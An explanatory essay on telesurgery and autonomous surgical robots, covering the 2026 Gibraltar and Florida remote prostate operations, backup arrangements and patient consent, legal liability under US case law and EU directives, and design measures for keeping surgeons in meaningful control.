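In March 2026, Prokar Dasgupta sat at a console in London and removed the prostate of Paul Buxton, a 62-year-old patient at St Bernard's Hospital in Gibraltar. According to Fox News, two urological surgeons on the team in Gibraltar, James Allen and Paul Hughes, were ready to step in if the connection dropped or complications occurred. The operation went smoothly, and they didn't have to intervene.

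Buxton had planned to travel to London for surgery, and Gibraltar patients who need this kind of operation often go to London or Madrid. That suggests the local hospital had less experience with it, but it doesn't show that Allen and Hughes couldn't have finished the operation. Libnanews, a Lebanese news site, notes that the public announcements from London and Gibraltar don't describe the backup protocol. Judging the backup would require knowing how many prostates Allen and Hughes had removed and how they would have continued without Dasgupta.

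On 25 October 2026, Vipul Patel operated from a hospital in Celebration, Florida, to remove the prostate of a 66-year-old man in a hospital 35 miles away in Minneola. NDTV's *Indian-American Doctor Performs Surgery From 56 Km Away In 1st Telerobotic Surgery* quotes a news release from AdventHealth, which runs both hospitals, saying that the surgeon Marcio Moschovas, a co-principal investigator of the study, provided on-site support. Mint's *Cancer surgery from 35 miles away* reports that AdventHealth said a qualified surgeon was in the operating room. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin surgeon removes cancer patient's prostate from 56 km away* reports that Moschovas and a medical team stayed beside the patient, ready to intervene.

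The FDA had authorised the operation as research, which doesn't mean it had approved the robot for ordinary use. AdventHealth stressed that a single case can't show that the technology is safe.

Patel and Moschovas both helped write the Society of Robotic Surgery's recommendations, so the backup surgeon in Florida was a specialist in telesurgery. Patel had taken a similar approach when he operated from Florida on a patient in Angola in June 2025. He said he always had his own team where the patient was, and that if communications failed they "would just take over and finish the case", according to The Independent's *Doctor uses robot to remotely perform surgery on patient*.

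That is the right precaution for an experiment. But if an expert team has to travel to the patient for every operation, telesurgery does little for hospitals that have no experts. The Florida case is also weak evidence about how a less experienced local surgeon would cope, and the Gibraltar reports contain too little detail to judge.

Artifon and colleagues reported that a loose cable led to a real takeover during surgery on a patient, but this happened near the end of the operation. Taking over halfway through a difficult dissection would have been a harder test.

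### When nobody present is a surgeon

In full telesurgery, the Japanese guidelines give primary responsibility to the remote surgeon and the emergency response to local staff who aren't surgeons. If the link is lost, the surgeon with primary responsibility can't reach the patient, and the staff at the bedside can't finish the operation.

The local anaesthetist can still support the patient's blood pressure and give blood, and trained nurses and engineers can switch off the cutter and undock the robot. If a phone line works, the remote surgeon can advise them. But if an artery is bleeding deep in the abdomen, the local staff may not have the skill to reach and clamp it.

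It would be unfair to blame a nurse for failing to do a surgeon's job. Most of the relevant choices came earlier, when the remote surgeon agreed to operate without a surgical backup and the hospital allowed it. Both had control over those choices and knew that a connection can fail, so the danger to the patient was foreseeable. The philosophical problem of a responsibility gap is therefore less serious here than it may seem. The practical problem is worse, because holding the right people responsible still leaves a bleeding patient without a surgeon in the room.

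Mori and colleagues don't require the parties to agree beforehand on how to share liability in full telesurgery. This may be because there is no local surgeon to share it with, but the local staff would need a clear agreement more than anyone. They should know what they must do, what they may refuse to do and who will answer for the decision to operate. Full telesurgery isn't possible in Japan yet, and Mori and colleagues say it would need extremely high reliability. It also wouldn't meet Fong and colleagues' requirement for a local surgeon. The case for it would be stronger in an emergency where the patient would die before any surgeon arrived than in a planned prostate removal.

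### What the patient agrees to

Under the Japanese guidelines, a local doctor must tell the patient that the remote surgeon will perform part of the operation and that the local team can safely continue if the equipment connecting the two sites fails. Whether the team can do so depends on the local surgeon, and the assurance may be overstated if he has done the procedure only once, with an instructor beside him.

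Fong and colleagues say the patient should also learn who is responsible for what, how the network or equipment could fail, what the alternatives are, and what will happen in an emergency, including conversion to another kind of surgery. According to Frenkel and colleagues, the Society of Robotic Surgery adds to this list the local surgeon's limitations and the probability that the remote surgeon will complete the operation.

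That probability is difficult to give honestly, because the rate of link loss is uncertain even after a trial as successful as the Chinese one. A surgeon could tell the patient how many operations the programme has done and how many needed a takeover. It would be just as useful to say how often the local surgeon has done this operation himself, and whether he will be in the room or elsewhere in the building.

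The patient should ideally be able to question both surgeons. Mori and colleagues consider a video meeting with the remote surgeon desirable but don't require it. Frenkel and colleagues report that the European Association of Urology says one should be arranged before surgery. They also propose a consent process in several stages, with both local and virtual conversations.

Even a well-informed patient may have little choice. Hanto warns that someone without access to a larger hospital may feel coerced into telesurgery. Buxton could have gone to London, but a patient who can't travel may accept a weak backup plan because the alternative is no operation. The patient's signature shows that the surgeons disclosed the risk, but it doesn't make the plan adequate. If the local team can't find a clamp when the artery bleeds, the hospital is still at fault.

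Hanto also wants patients to know who will treat them after the operation. He compares telesurgery to itinerant surgery, in which a surgeon operates at a rural hospital and then leaves. The American College of Surgeons' policy allows this only if the surgeon remains readily accessible if complications arise. A remote surgeon is never at the hospital, so the patient needs to know before the operation whether local surgeons will treat a complication or send them to a larger hospital, and what risks a transfer would involve.

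## How law assigns liability for harm

A patient injured in a robotic operation may need money for further surgery and lost income long before anyone has worked out who deserves blame. Liability law deals with the money. It can require a company to pay for a defective robot even if every engineer there was careful, and it can leave a patient with nothing because he can't prove what went wrong. He can usually make three kinds of claim:

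| Claim | What the patient must prove | What autonomy makes harder to prove | What a network makes harder to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence by a surgeon | Her care fell below a competent surgeon's, and this caused the injury. | That she could have prevented a movement she didn't choose | That her hand caused the injury, rather than delay or a frozen picture |
| Negligence by a hospital | An employee was negligent or the hospital neglected its own duties, and this caused the injury. | That better checks on the software would have changed the outcome | Which of two hospitals had the duty |
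| Product liability | The robot was defective or came with inadequate warnings, and this caused the injury. | That a learned policy's rare mistake is a defect | That the robot failed, rather than the connection |

### Suing the surgeon

*Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, a white paper by Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues for the American surgical society SAGES, defines the standard of care as the skill and care that a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would provide in similar circumstances. This definition works well for common operations, because other surgeons can testify about what they would have done. It is harder to apply when a robot uses a learned policy to clear fat from an artery, because very few surgeons can say what a competent colleague would do while the robot works.

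If the policy tears the artery, the patient could argue that the surgeon should have stopped the robot. That claim would probably fail if the instrument reached the artery in 0.8 seconds and stopping it took 1.5. He could also argue that she should never have delegated the step. That argument is stronger if his tissue was badly inflamed and the developer had warned against using the policy on inflamed tissue.

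American courts have historically been reluctant to excuse doctors who relied on faulty tools. Hashimoto and colleagues report that courts have held doctors liable for relying on mistaken clinical guidelines or diagnostic software, because a doctor must verify critical information independently. A doctor can check a guideline before acting on it, so the same reasoning applies fairly well to a bone-cutting plan that the surgeon approves in advance, but much less well to a robot's movement that ends before the surgeon understands it.

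Rejecting an AI's advice may not protect a surgeon from liability either. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey of the public in which rejecting an AI's advice to depart from standard care did not make doctors less likely to be held liable after a bad outcome. Members of the public serve on juries, but survey answers are weak evidence of how jurors would decide after hearing experts for both sides.

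Telesurgery makes causation harder to prove. *Telemedicine Applications in the Era of COVID-19* (Bailo, Gibelli and colleagues, 2021) points out that a machine processes everything the remote surgeon does, so a bug or a maintenance fault can injure the patient even when the surgeon's movement is perfect. The patient, who was under anaesthetic at the time, has to show whether a surgeon's mistake or an equipment fault caused the injury.

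### Suing the hospital

A hospital can be liable for an employee's negligence even if the hospital itself did nothing wrong. In the United States, though, many surgeons belong to private practices, so a patient may have to show that the hospital neglected its own duties. These include credentialing, which means deciding which surgeons may perform which procedures.

For AI, Hashimoto and colleagues add duties to vet the system before adopting it, monitor its performance, install updates and withdraw it if it performs badly. A patient would still have to show that a failure to carry out one of these duties caused his injury. If a hospital never checked how often its robot tore arteries, the patient would have to show that a check would have revealed a problem serious enough for the hospital to stop using the robot before his operation.

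In telesurgery, the patient's hospital and the remote surgeon's hospital may each assume that the other has checked the surgeon's skills. The two hospitals can agree in writing how to share the cost of a claim, as the Japanese guidelines recommend for telesurgical support. The patient could generally still sue either hospital, because he didn't sign the agreement.

### Suing the manufacturer

A product can be defective because of its design, a fault in one machine, or inadequate warnings from the manufacturer about its dangers. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, a surgical AI could lead to liability if coding errors or biased training data produced the wrong recommendation. A developer might also be liable for not warning that nobody had validated the system for certain patients.

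It is unclear when a learned policy's mistake counts as a defect. Suppose a policy tears an artery in one out of 300 operations and human surgeons do so in one out of 200. The manufacturer can argue that its robot is safer than human surgeons. The patient can reply that no competent surgeon would have torn his artery, which was easy to see. Both may be right, and the result could depend on whether the court compares average injury rates or looks at the movement that hurt him.

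Contracts can also change who ultimately pays. Hashimoto and colleagues note that companies supplying AI to hospitals may include disclaimers and indemnity clauses, under which one party agrees to cover the other's losses. A hospital could therefore end up paying for a mistake in software it had no way to inspect.

### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court mainly considered how duties are divided between manufacturer, hospital and surgeon. In September 2008, Fred Taylor had his prostate removed with a da Vinci robot at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State. His surgeon had done between 80 and 100 open prostate removals but only two with the robot, both supervised by an experienced user. Taylor's operation was the surgeon's first robotic prostate removal without supervision.

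Intuitive advised surgeons to choose simple cases for their first unsupervised operations. It told them not to operate on patients who had a body mass index of 30 or more or who had already had lower abdominal surgery. It also told them to tilt the patient steeply head-down. Taylor had a body mass index of 39 and had already had three lower abdominal operations. Because of his weight, the surgeon didn't tilt him steeply.

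During the operation, Taylor's rectum tore. The surgeon switched to open surgery, and a colleague repaired the tear. Taylor then suffered respiratory failure, kidney failure and infection. He was left incontinent and unable to walk without help, and he died about four years later. He had sued the surgeon, the surgeon's partner, their practice and the hospital, and later Intuitive. All except Intuitive settled. At trial, the jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in its warnings to the surgeon.

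His widow, Josette Taylor, argued on appeal that Intuitive should also have warned the hospital. Intuitive relied on the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a manufacturer can fulfil its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who then decides what to tell them. The Washington Supreme Court held that the doctrine covers only warnings meant for the patient. Nobody expects a surgeon to pass the manufacturer's warnings on to the hospital, which needs them to decide how much training to require. Harrison required two supervised operations, while other hospitals in the state required three or four. Experts testified that surgeons weren't confident with the robot until they had done 150 to 250 operations.

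The court therefore recognised separate duties. The manufacturer had to warn both the surgeon and the hospital that bought the robot. The hospital had to make sure its surgeons were competent. The surgeon had to use the warnings to choose suitable patients and advise them.

The court also held that strict liability applied to the warnings, so Intuitive could be liable for inadequate warnings even if it had taken reasonable care over them. But because the surgeon had ignored very specific warnings, the court allowed a future jury to consider whether his negligence was a superseding cause, one that breaks the link between the manufacturer's failure and the injury. The court ordered a new trial, so its decision doesn't establish that Intuitive's warnings were inadequate or that they caused the injury.

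Justice Madsen agreed that Intuitive had to warn the hospital but dissented because she thought only the hospital could sue over a breach of that duty. Josette Taylor had also already settled her claim about the hospital's credentialing. The point about the settlement is fair, but letting only the hospital sue would leave the duty with little force, because the patient suffers the injury and a hospital that has lost nothing has little reason to sue.

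Yeary (2017), writing from the perspective of manufacturers' defense lawyers, called the decision "bizarre" and complained that the court cited no precedent for the new duty. The court based the duty on Washington's product liability statute, which requires adequate warnings "with the product", and reasoned that the product goes to the hospital. Courts in states with different statutes may not follow the decision.

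The decision could matter more for autonomous robots than it did for the da Vinci. A surgeon can tell when she is struggling with a new instrument, but she may have no way to tell that a robot was trained without data from patients like hers. If the developer warns the hospital as well as the surgeon, the hospital can forbid all its surgeons from using the robot on those patients. In telesurgery, one hospital might buy the robot and another the console. By the court's reasoning, both hospitals would need warnings about what the robot does when the connection between them fails.

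### Europe's new product liability law

European countries are about to make product claims easier. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, the new product liability directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* says it will apply to products that reach the market or enter service after that date. As of October 2026, injured patients still depend on national laws based on the 1985 directive, and those laws will continue to apply to robots already on the market by the deadline.

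A later software update could change that. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats a substantially modified product as newly on the market from the moment it is modified. A 2027 update that let an older robot sew by itself would probably be a substantial modification, while a small bug fix would not.

The new law covers software, whether it runs on the robot or over a network, and treats its developer as a manufacturer. It also counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, so a hospital that trained its own surgical policy might be liable as one. National law still governs negligence claims against hospitals and surgeons.

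A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Once he has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. In some situations, the court must also presume part of his case unless the company disproves it:

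| Situation | What the court presumes | Possible surgical example |
|---|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence. | The product was defective. | A developer withholds its test results. |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. | The product was defective. | A robot doesn't record its operation as the law requires. |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm. | The product was defective. | A gripper snaps shut while the surgeon's hand is still. |
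| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect. | The defect caused the harm. | A robot that misjudges positions drills into the wrong place. |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely. | A defect, a causal link or both | A learned policy tears an artery for reasons nobody can reconstruct. |

The last presumption could help patients most. Lawmakers mention innovative medical devices and machine learning as sources of excessive difficulty, and a patient wouldn't have to explain how the AI worked. The patient would still have to show that a defect was likely, and one torn artery might not be enough, because arteries also tear when careful human surgeons operate.

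The developer's best defence might be development risk, under which a company isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so the company can't rely only on its own tests having found nothing.

This defence is awkward to apply to a learned policy. According to the directive's introductory recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes, but the defence is in the directive's binding articles. If a developer proved that no known test would have revealed the tear, a court would have to decide how much weight to give the recital. Member states may also exclude the defence for particular kinds of products, so the same claim could succeed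 in one country and fail in another.

### Distracted surgeons and lost connections

Manufacturers will often argue that the surgeon should have prevented the injury. Under the European directive, this argument won't reduce what they owe the patient if the robot was defective. Their liability can fall only if the patient, or someone the patient is responsible for, was at fault. Manufacturers may still try to recover money from the surgeon under national law. In Washington, by contrast, the surgeon's negligence could have freed Intuitive from liability altogether.

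Under the directive, warnings alone can't make a defective product safe. Manufacturers must also allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the lawmakers' examples include a machine operator losing concentration. A manufacturer that expects a surgeon to watch a robot without a lapse, even after dozens of uneventful operations, may therefore have designed a defective product, even if the manual tells her to watch it at all times. This gives surgeons some protection from being blamed for failures they had little control over, because the patient can claim from the manufacturer without showing that the surgeon was careful.

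Under the directive, internet access doesn't count as part of a product, and a manufacturer isn't liable for the internet provider's failures. But a product that relies on internet access can be defective if it doesn't stay safe when the connection fails.

Even if the manufacturer did not cause the outage, it is then responsible for what the robot does when the signal stops. If the robot keeps burning tissue, the patient has a strong claim. It is harder to say whether the robot is defective if it holds still while gripping tissue that then tears. The manufacturer could argue that every alternative was more dangerous, and that it designed the robot for use with a surgeon beside the patient. If the hospital instead used the robot for full telesurgery, the patient would probably have a stronger claim against the hospital.

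### The AI Act and the medical device rules

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build AI systems and how organisations use them, but it doesn't govern compensation for harm. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the person overseeing one can understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, override that output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires a hospital using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

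These duties don't yet apply to surgical robots. According to a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force that month moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Once the duties apply, breaking them could help a patient win compensation, because a product that fails to meet a mandatory safety rule is presumed defective. A robot with no means of stopping would be an easy case. The case would be harder if the robot had a stop pedal that the surgeon couldn't press in time, because it would have the required control but one could reasonably doubt that she could oversee it effectively.

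The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 already applies to surgical robots. Manufacturers must show that a device is safe and performs as intended, and for riskier devices an independent organisation checks this before sale. Manufacturers must also report serious incidents and have enough financial cover for potential claims. A court can still find a robot defective after it has passed these checks.

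### Cleared robots and experimental ones

In the United States, the FDA clears many surgical robots for sale for particular uses because the manufacturer has shown that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. An investigational device exemption only allows researchers to use a device on patients in a study of its safety and effectiveness. The FDA allowed the Florida telesurgery only as research.

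FDA clearance doesn't settle liability either. The agency had cleared the da Vinci for prostate removal in 2001, seven years before Taylor's operation, but the courts still considered whether Intuitive's warnings were adequate.

Software can also change after clearance. Hashimoto and colleagues describe "predetermined change control plans", in which a developer tells the FDA in advance what it expects to change and how it will retrain and update the system. The developer can then make those changes without a new application. This is sensible for software that improves with more data, but a patient's lawyers would need to know which version was running on the day of the injury.

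American rules for autonomous and remote surgery are still developing. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, reported on 28 September that the FDA had issued draft guidance and planned a two-day public workshop on evaluating robots with autonomous or remote capabilities. A few days later, Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that guidance on AI and surgical robots was among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027. Draft guidance sets out what the agency proposes and doesn't bind manufacturers.

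### When surgeon and patient are in different places

A remote surgeon may need a licence both where she works and where the patient is. Jacobs notes that surgeons operating across American state lines would need a licence for each state. The Florida operation avoided this problem because both hospitals were in the same state. Bailo and colleagues warn that a surgeon licensed only at home might be breaking the law by operating on a patient elsewhere. Licensing is separate from negligence, which depends on how carefully the surgeon operates.

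When a patient is injured in cross-border remote surgery, a court must first decide whether it can hear the case and then which country's law to apply. Bailo and colleagues report that the most widely accepted view favours the law of the place where the patient is. Another view treats the patient as if he had been transported to the surgeon's country, but they find no legal support for it. In 2021 they wrote that no international legislation governed telesurgery.

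Applying the law of the patient's location seems fairer, because the patient may never have left town, while the surgeon chose to operate there. But it doesn't guarantee that the patient can collect any money. When Patel operated from Florida on a patient in Angola, under the usual view, Angolan law would have applied if something had gone wrong. The patient might then have had to sue in Florida and ask an American court to apply Angolan law, or win in Angola and try to enforce the judgment abroad. Patients would benefit from knowing before the operation where they could sue and whether the surgeon's insurance covered operations in their country.

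If the robot came from outside the EU, the new directive lets patients in the EU claim from the company that imported it or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, so they don't have to pursue a manufacturer in China or the United States.

### Can a network operator be liable?

Bailo and colleagues list the organisation offering the operation, the software producer and the data-transmission provider among the parties who might have to pay for harm caused by latency. They found no law regulating latency in telesurgery, so a patient can't simply show that the delay exceeded a legal limit.

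In the earlier example, a network operator rerouted traffic without telling the hospital, shortly before the picture froze and the remote surgeon tore a vessel. The patient would probably have to prove that the operator owed him a duty of care, that rerouting without notice was careless, and that the freeze caused the tear. The operator may not have known that the line carried surgery. The hospital would have a stronger claim than the patient if its contract with the operator promised a stable connection and notice of changes. It could compensate the patient and try to recover the money from the operator, although contracts often limit such claims.

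European law treats a digital service as part of the robot if the robot needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer controls it. Ordinary internet access doesn't count. If the manufacturer runs a service that compresses the video and switches between two network connections, that service would probably count as a component. A patient injured because it switched too late could then claim against the manufacturer without proving negligence. But the patient would first have to find out whether the delay arose in the service or in the connection, and only the companies are likely to have that information.

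### What injury reports can and can't prove

Patients and journalists often look for evidence in the reports of malfunctions and injuries that the FDA collects. The study that Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues cited for its figures on patient positioning counted 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions in robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013. Because these figures come from reports, they can include deaths the robot didn't cause and omit injuries nobody reported.

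A more recent example is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) found that in roughly the three years before the manufacturer added AI in 2021, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterward, the agency received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. They described injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these allegedly involved the system giving surgeons the wrong location for an instrument inside the patient's head.

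The increase in reports, from fewer than three a year to about 25, is a good reason to investigate, but calculating the risk would require knowing how many operations used TruDi in each period. If surgeons used it nine times as often, the rate of reports per operation might not have changed. The reports also don't show whether the AI, another part of the system or the surgeon caused an injury. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says they show only that the system was in use when something went wrong.

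Tangermann's *AI-Powered Surgery Tool Repeatedly Injuring Patients, Lawsuits Claim* describes lawsuits by two patients who had strokes. Erin Ralph alleges that the system misled her surgeon in 2022 and caused him to injure a carotid artery, one of the main arteries to the brain. Donna Fernihough alleges that Acclarent, the company that added the AI, aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both cases, and Reuters could not independently verify them. Both cases were still in progress in early 2026.

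To win a product claim, the TruDi patients have to show that wrong information from the system led to their injuries, while the company can argue that the surgeon should have recognised the anatomy without it. Autonomous robots would raise the same problem, but these cases can't establish how courts would treat a robot that cuts by itself, because TruDi doesn't move instruments.

Recalls offer broader evidence about AI devices, though not specifically about surgery. Reuters cites an analysis by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale that linked 60 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came less than a year after authorisation, roughly twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. That suggests some problems emerge only once hospitals use a device. But a recall can be for a minor software correction, so recall counts don't show how many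 patients were hurt.

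## Designs that keep a person accountable at each stage

Long before a court decides who pays for an injury, engineers and hospitals decide whether anyone will have enough control and knowledge to answer for it. The goal is usually called meaningful human control, a term from the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) notes that many other fields now use it for the kind of control that should prevent responsibility gaps.

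### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts in its environment. Tracing requires that the system's actions can be linked to at least one person who understands its abilities and possible effects, and who knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

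Whether a system tracks reasons depends on what it would have done in different circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. A surgical policy could learn to recognise the cystic duct by a clip that surgeons in the training videos usually placed beside it. It might pass hundreds of tests and then cut the wrong duct in a patient whose clip was somewhere else. No system tracks reasons perfectly, so somebody has to decide how reliable it must be for a particular task.

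Tracing bases responsibility on an earlier choice, as people ordinarily do when they blame a drunk driver. He may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. With a robot, a surgeon, a hospital manager or an engineer may have made the earlier choice.

One person must understand both how the system performs and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose the engineers know that their control policy performs badly on scarred tissue but think the surgeon is responsible for using it. The surgeon accepts that responsibility but doesn't know about the problem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same situation with programmers and military commanders, and they count it as a responsibility gap even though every role is filled.

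On this account, being in the room is neither necessary nor sufficient for a surgeon to have meaningful control. A surgeon who is present may have a button to press but no information about when to press it, while a remote surgeon can have control through technology. Meaningful control also doesn't guarantee a good decision. A hospital that knowingly ran full telesurgery without a backup to save money could meet both conditions. It would clearly be to blame for the result, but that would do little to help the patient.

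### How much control each level of autonomy needs

Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to surgery in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*. They use "meaningful" to rule out "perfunctory validation", in which a person approves the robot's actions without the time or the grounds to judge them.

At Level 0, they think the surgeon keeps meaningful control by design and see no substantial problem of responsibility, because she can see whether the robot's scaled and steadied movements match her intentions and correct them if they don't. This argument is convincing when the console is in the operating room. In telesurgery the robot may also be at Level 0, but a surgeon watching video delayed by two seconds can't see immediately whether the movements match her intentions, as the argument assumes. Telesurgery therefore needs its own safeguards even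 when software chooses none of the movements.

At Level 1, the surgeon needs a way to override a boundary the robot enforces, and enough time and information to decide whether she should. Ficuciello and colleagues expect her to check a boundary drawn by machine-learning software more closely than one she drew herself, for example by checking it more often.

At Level 2, Ficuciello and colleagues compare ROBODOC, which mills bone, with STAR, which sews bowel. They conclude that the same kind of intermittent supervision won't suit both, because bowel moves during the operation and bone keeps its shape. They leave out Levels 4 and 5 as too speculative.

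Hospitals could usefully consider three things when setting supervision rules: what the robot does by itself, where in the body it does it, and how it works out its movements. Two Level 2 robots can differ so much in where they operate and how they work out their movements that a rule based on level alone would be too strict for one or too lax for the other.

### Limiting the delegated step

Wang and colleagues propose an endoscopic copilot that is allowed to choose small movements only within "pre-approved safety envelopes". For suturing, such an envelope might set a region around the wound, a maximum speed and force, and a rule that the robot pauses if blood covers a quarter of the camera image. The surgeon still can't predict each movement, but she can predict the worst the robot should do, which restores some of her control.

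Changing the surroundings can also help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car unable to cope safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful control if it had a separate lane. Similarly, a surgeon could clear the bowel out of the way before letting the robot sew.

These limits do nothing if they are too wide. A permitted region that covers the whole abdomen will never stop the robot, even if a form lists it as a safeguard. Developers could report how often each limit took effect in testing, so that hospitals could tell which ones matter.

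Wang and colleagues also want their robot to keep learning from the operations it performs. The envelope would still apply, but the hospital's tests and the surgeon's experience would be of an earlier version of the policy. Someone would need to approve each change before the robot used it on a patient, or the knowledge that tracing requires would go out of date.

### Approving irreversible actions

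Kilmer and colleagues built a kidney robot that couldn't cut until a supervisor had approved the path. Requiring approval gives the supervisor control over the choice and time to understand it. This requirement makes most sense for irreversible actions, such as cutting and burning. Stitches are a borderline case because a surgeon can remove one, but the needle holes may still bleed.

Approval requests stop being a safeguard when they come too often. A surgeon who has approved 80 harmless movements in a row is likely to approve a harmful one as well. A very low rejection rate is a warning sign that surgeons are approving plans without checking them, though it may also mean that the plans are good. A hospital could tell the difference by mixing bad plans into simulator sessions and recording how often surgeons reject them.

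A surgeon approves a cut based on the tissue she sees, but the tissue may move before the robot makes the cut. The robot should therefore cancel the approval if the tissue shifts by more than a set distance or if a few seconds pass. In telesurgery, it should also check which video frame she was looking at when she approved the cut, and cancel the approval if the link fails before the cut begins.

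### Showing uncertainty

A surgeon can supervise better if she knows when the software's confidence is low. Wang and colleagues want their robot to act more cautiously as its uncertainty grows, and to show details of its reasoning when its confidence is low or when the surgeon asks for them.

Even a fairly accurate warning system can be wrong most of the times it warns. Suppose a robot misplaces one stitch in 100, and the system flags nine out of ten bad stitches but also one in ten good ones. Over 1,000 stitches, the surgeon sees 9 correct warnings and 99 false ones. Because only one warning in 12 is correct, she may soon stop checking them closely.

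The opposite failure is harder to notice. The software that relied on snow could have misclassified a husky in snow with high confidence. A display can show only the uncertainty that the software calculates, so the robot may be wrong even when no warning appears.

A warning can also shift blame unfairly onto the surgeon. If an amber warning light is on for half the operation, the manufacturer can say after any injury that it warned the surgeon. It would be fairer to make the robot pause when its confidence falls below a limit, so that the surgeon has time to act on the warning.

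### One holder of operating authority

A telesurgery robot with two consoles and its own software has three possible sources of commands. If it combined them, nobody could tell who had chosen a movement. Giving operating authority to one surgeon at a time avoids this. When the robot performs a delegated step, the surgeon who started that step should keep the authority, because software can't be held responsible.

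The right to stop the robot should be separate from the right to move it. The local surgeon and the nurse standing next to the robot's arms each need a stop button that works no matter who has the right to move the robot.

The Japanese guidelines require the console to record each change of authority, but an accurate record can still mislead. For example, the remote surgeon might be listed as holding authority for ten seconds during which her video was frozen. A better rule would suspend her authority as soon as her video stopped, and give it to the local surgeon only once he was at his console and had accepted it. The log might then have a gap of a few seconds when nobody held authority, but that is more useful than listing a surgeon who couldn't see.

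The names recorded must also match the people who used the robot. Mori and colleagues want the robot to authenticate its users and restrict access to those who need it. If everyone in a department shares a password, the log shows which console was used but not who used it.

### Agreeing on the fallback beforehand

If the surgeons have approved a robot's fallback behaviour, what it does after they lose command of it can be traced to people who understood and accepted that behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar arrangement in aviation, where collision avoidance systems steer aircraft apart in split-second emergencies. Pilots normally defer to these systems but can override them. Pilots also have a duty to check beforehand that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check feasible.

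For telesurgical support, Mori and colleagues require the local and remote teams to meet before the operation, discuss what to do if remote surgery becomes difficult, and record the result in the patient's medical record. That meeting would be a good time to choose a fallback for each step, since holding the instruments still may be suitable during dissection but not when a clip is half closed.

The agreement means little if it is only a promise that the robot "will enter a safe state". Surgeons would learn much more from watching what the robot does when its connection drops while a needle is halfway through a model organ. They could then refuse the fallback, change it, or decide not to delegate that step.

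### Logs with a common clock

A log can help people explain an operation afterwards, but it can't give anyone control during the operation. To support an explanation, the log has to combine the surgeon's commands, the robot's movements, the video, the state of the network, changes of authority, approvals and the software version.

The console's and robot's clocks must also agree. Suppose a remote surgeon's command to release some tissue reaches the robot 0.1 seconds before the tissue tears. The console records when the command arrived, but its clock is 0.4 seconds ahead of the robot's. When investigators compare the two logs, the surgeon appears to have released the tissue 0.3 seconds after it tore.

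Hospitals should save the video as it appeared on the remote surgeon's screen, as well as the original from the endoscope. The original may clearly show a bleeding vessel that the surgeon never saw because her picture had frozen. Without the recording from her screen, investigators could mistake a network fault for carelessness.

Even a complete log is useless if nobody reads it or only the manufacturer can decode it. Each hospital should keep a readable copy and review some uneventful operations as well as those that went badly. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues recommend a standard reporting system that includes near misses, partly because healthcare providers may be reluctant to report problems that could expose them to liability. Such a system should record events like a ten-second link loss that hurt nobody.

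### Robot Impact Assessment, Robo-Terms and HOT-Bot

These measures work only if someone checks that they are in place. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, at Leiden University, propose a Robot Impact Assessment with six steps:

1. Establish who is involved, what each is responsible for, and whether they have the training and equipment.
2. Describe the robot, including which tasks it does autonomously.
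3. Identify the laws that apply.
4. Estimate how likely each failure is, how likely someone is to detect it, and how badly it could hurt the patient.
5. Decide how to reduce each risk, who must do so, and which risks will remain.
6. Consult the people involved, and settle who monitors the process and where to report malfunctions.

Estimating the chance of detection is particularly useful, because a rare failure can do more harm than a common one if nobody notices it. Other parts are too easy to fill in. For example, one question is simply whether the robot is safe to use, and a hospital that has just bought one will probably answer yes. The list mentions stalling and breakdown but not loss of the network connection, so a hospital planning telesurgery would need to add a question about that.

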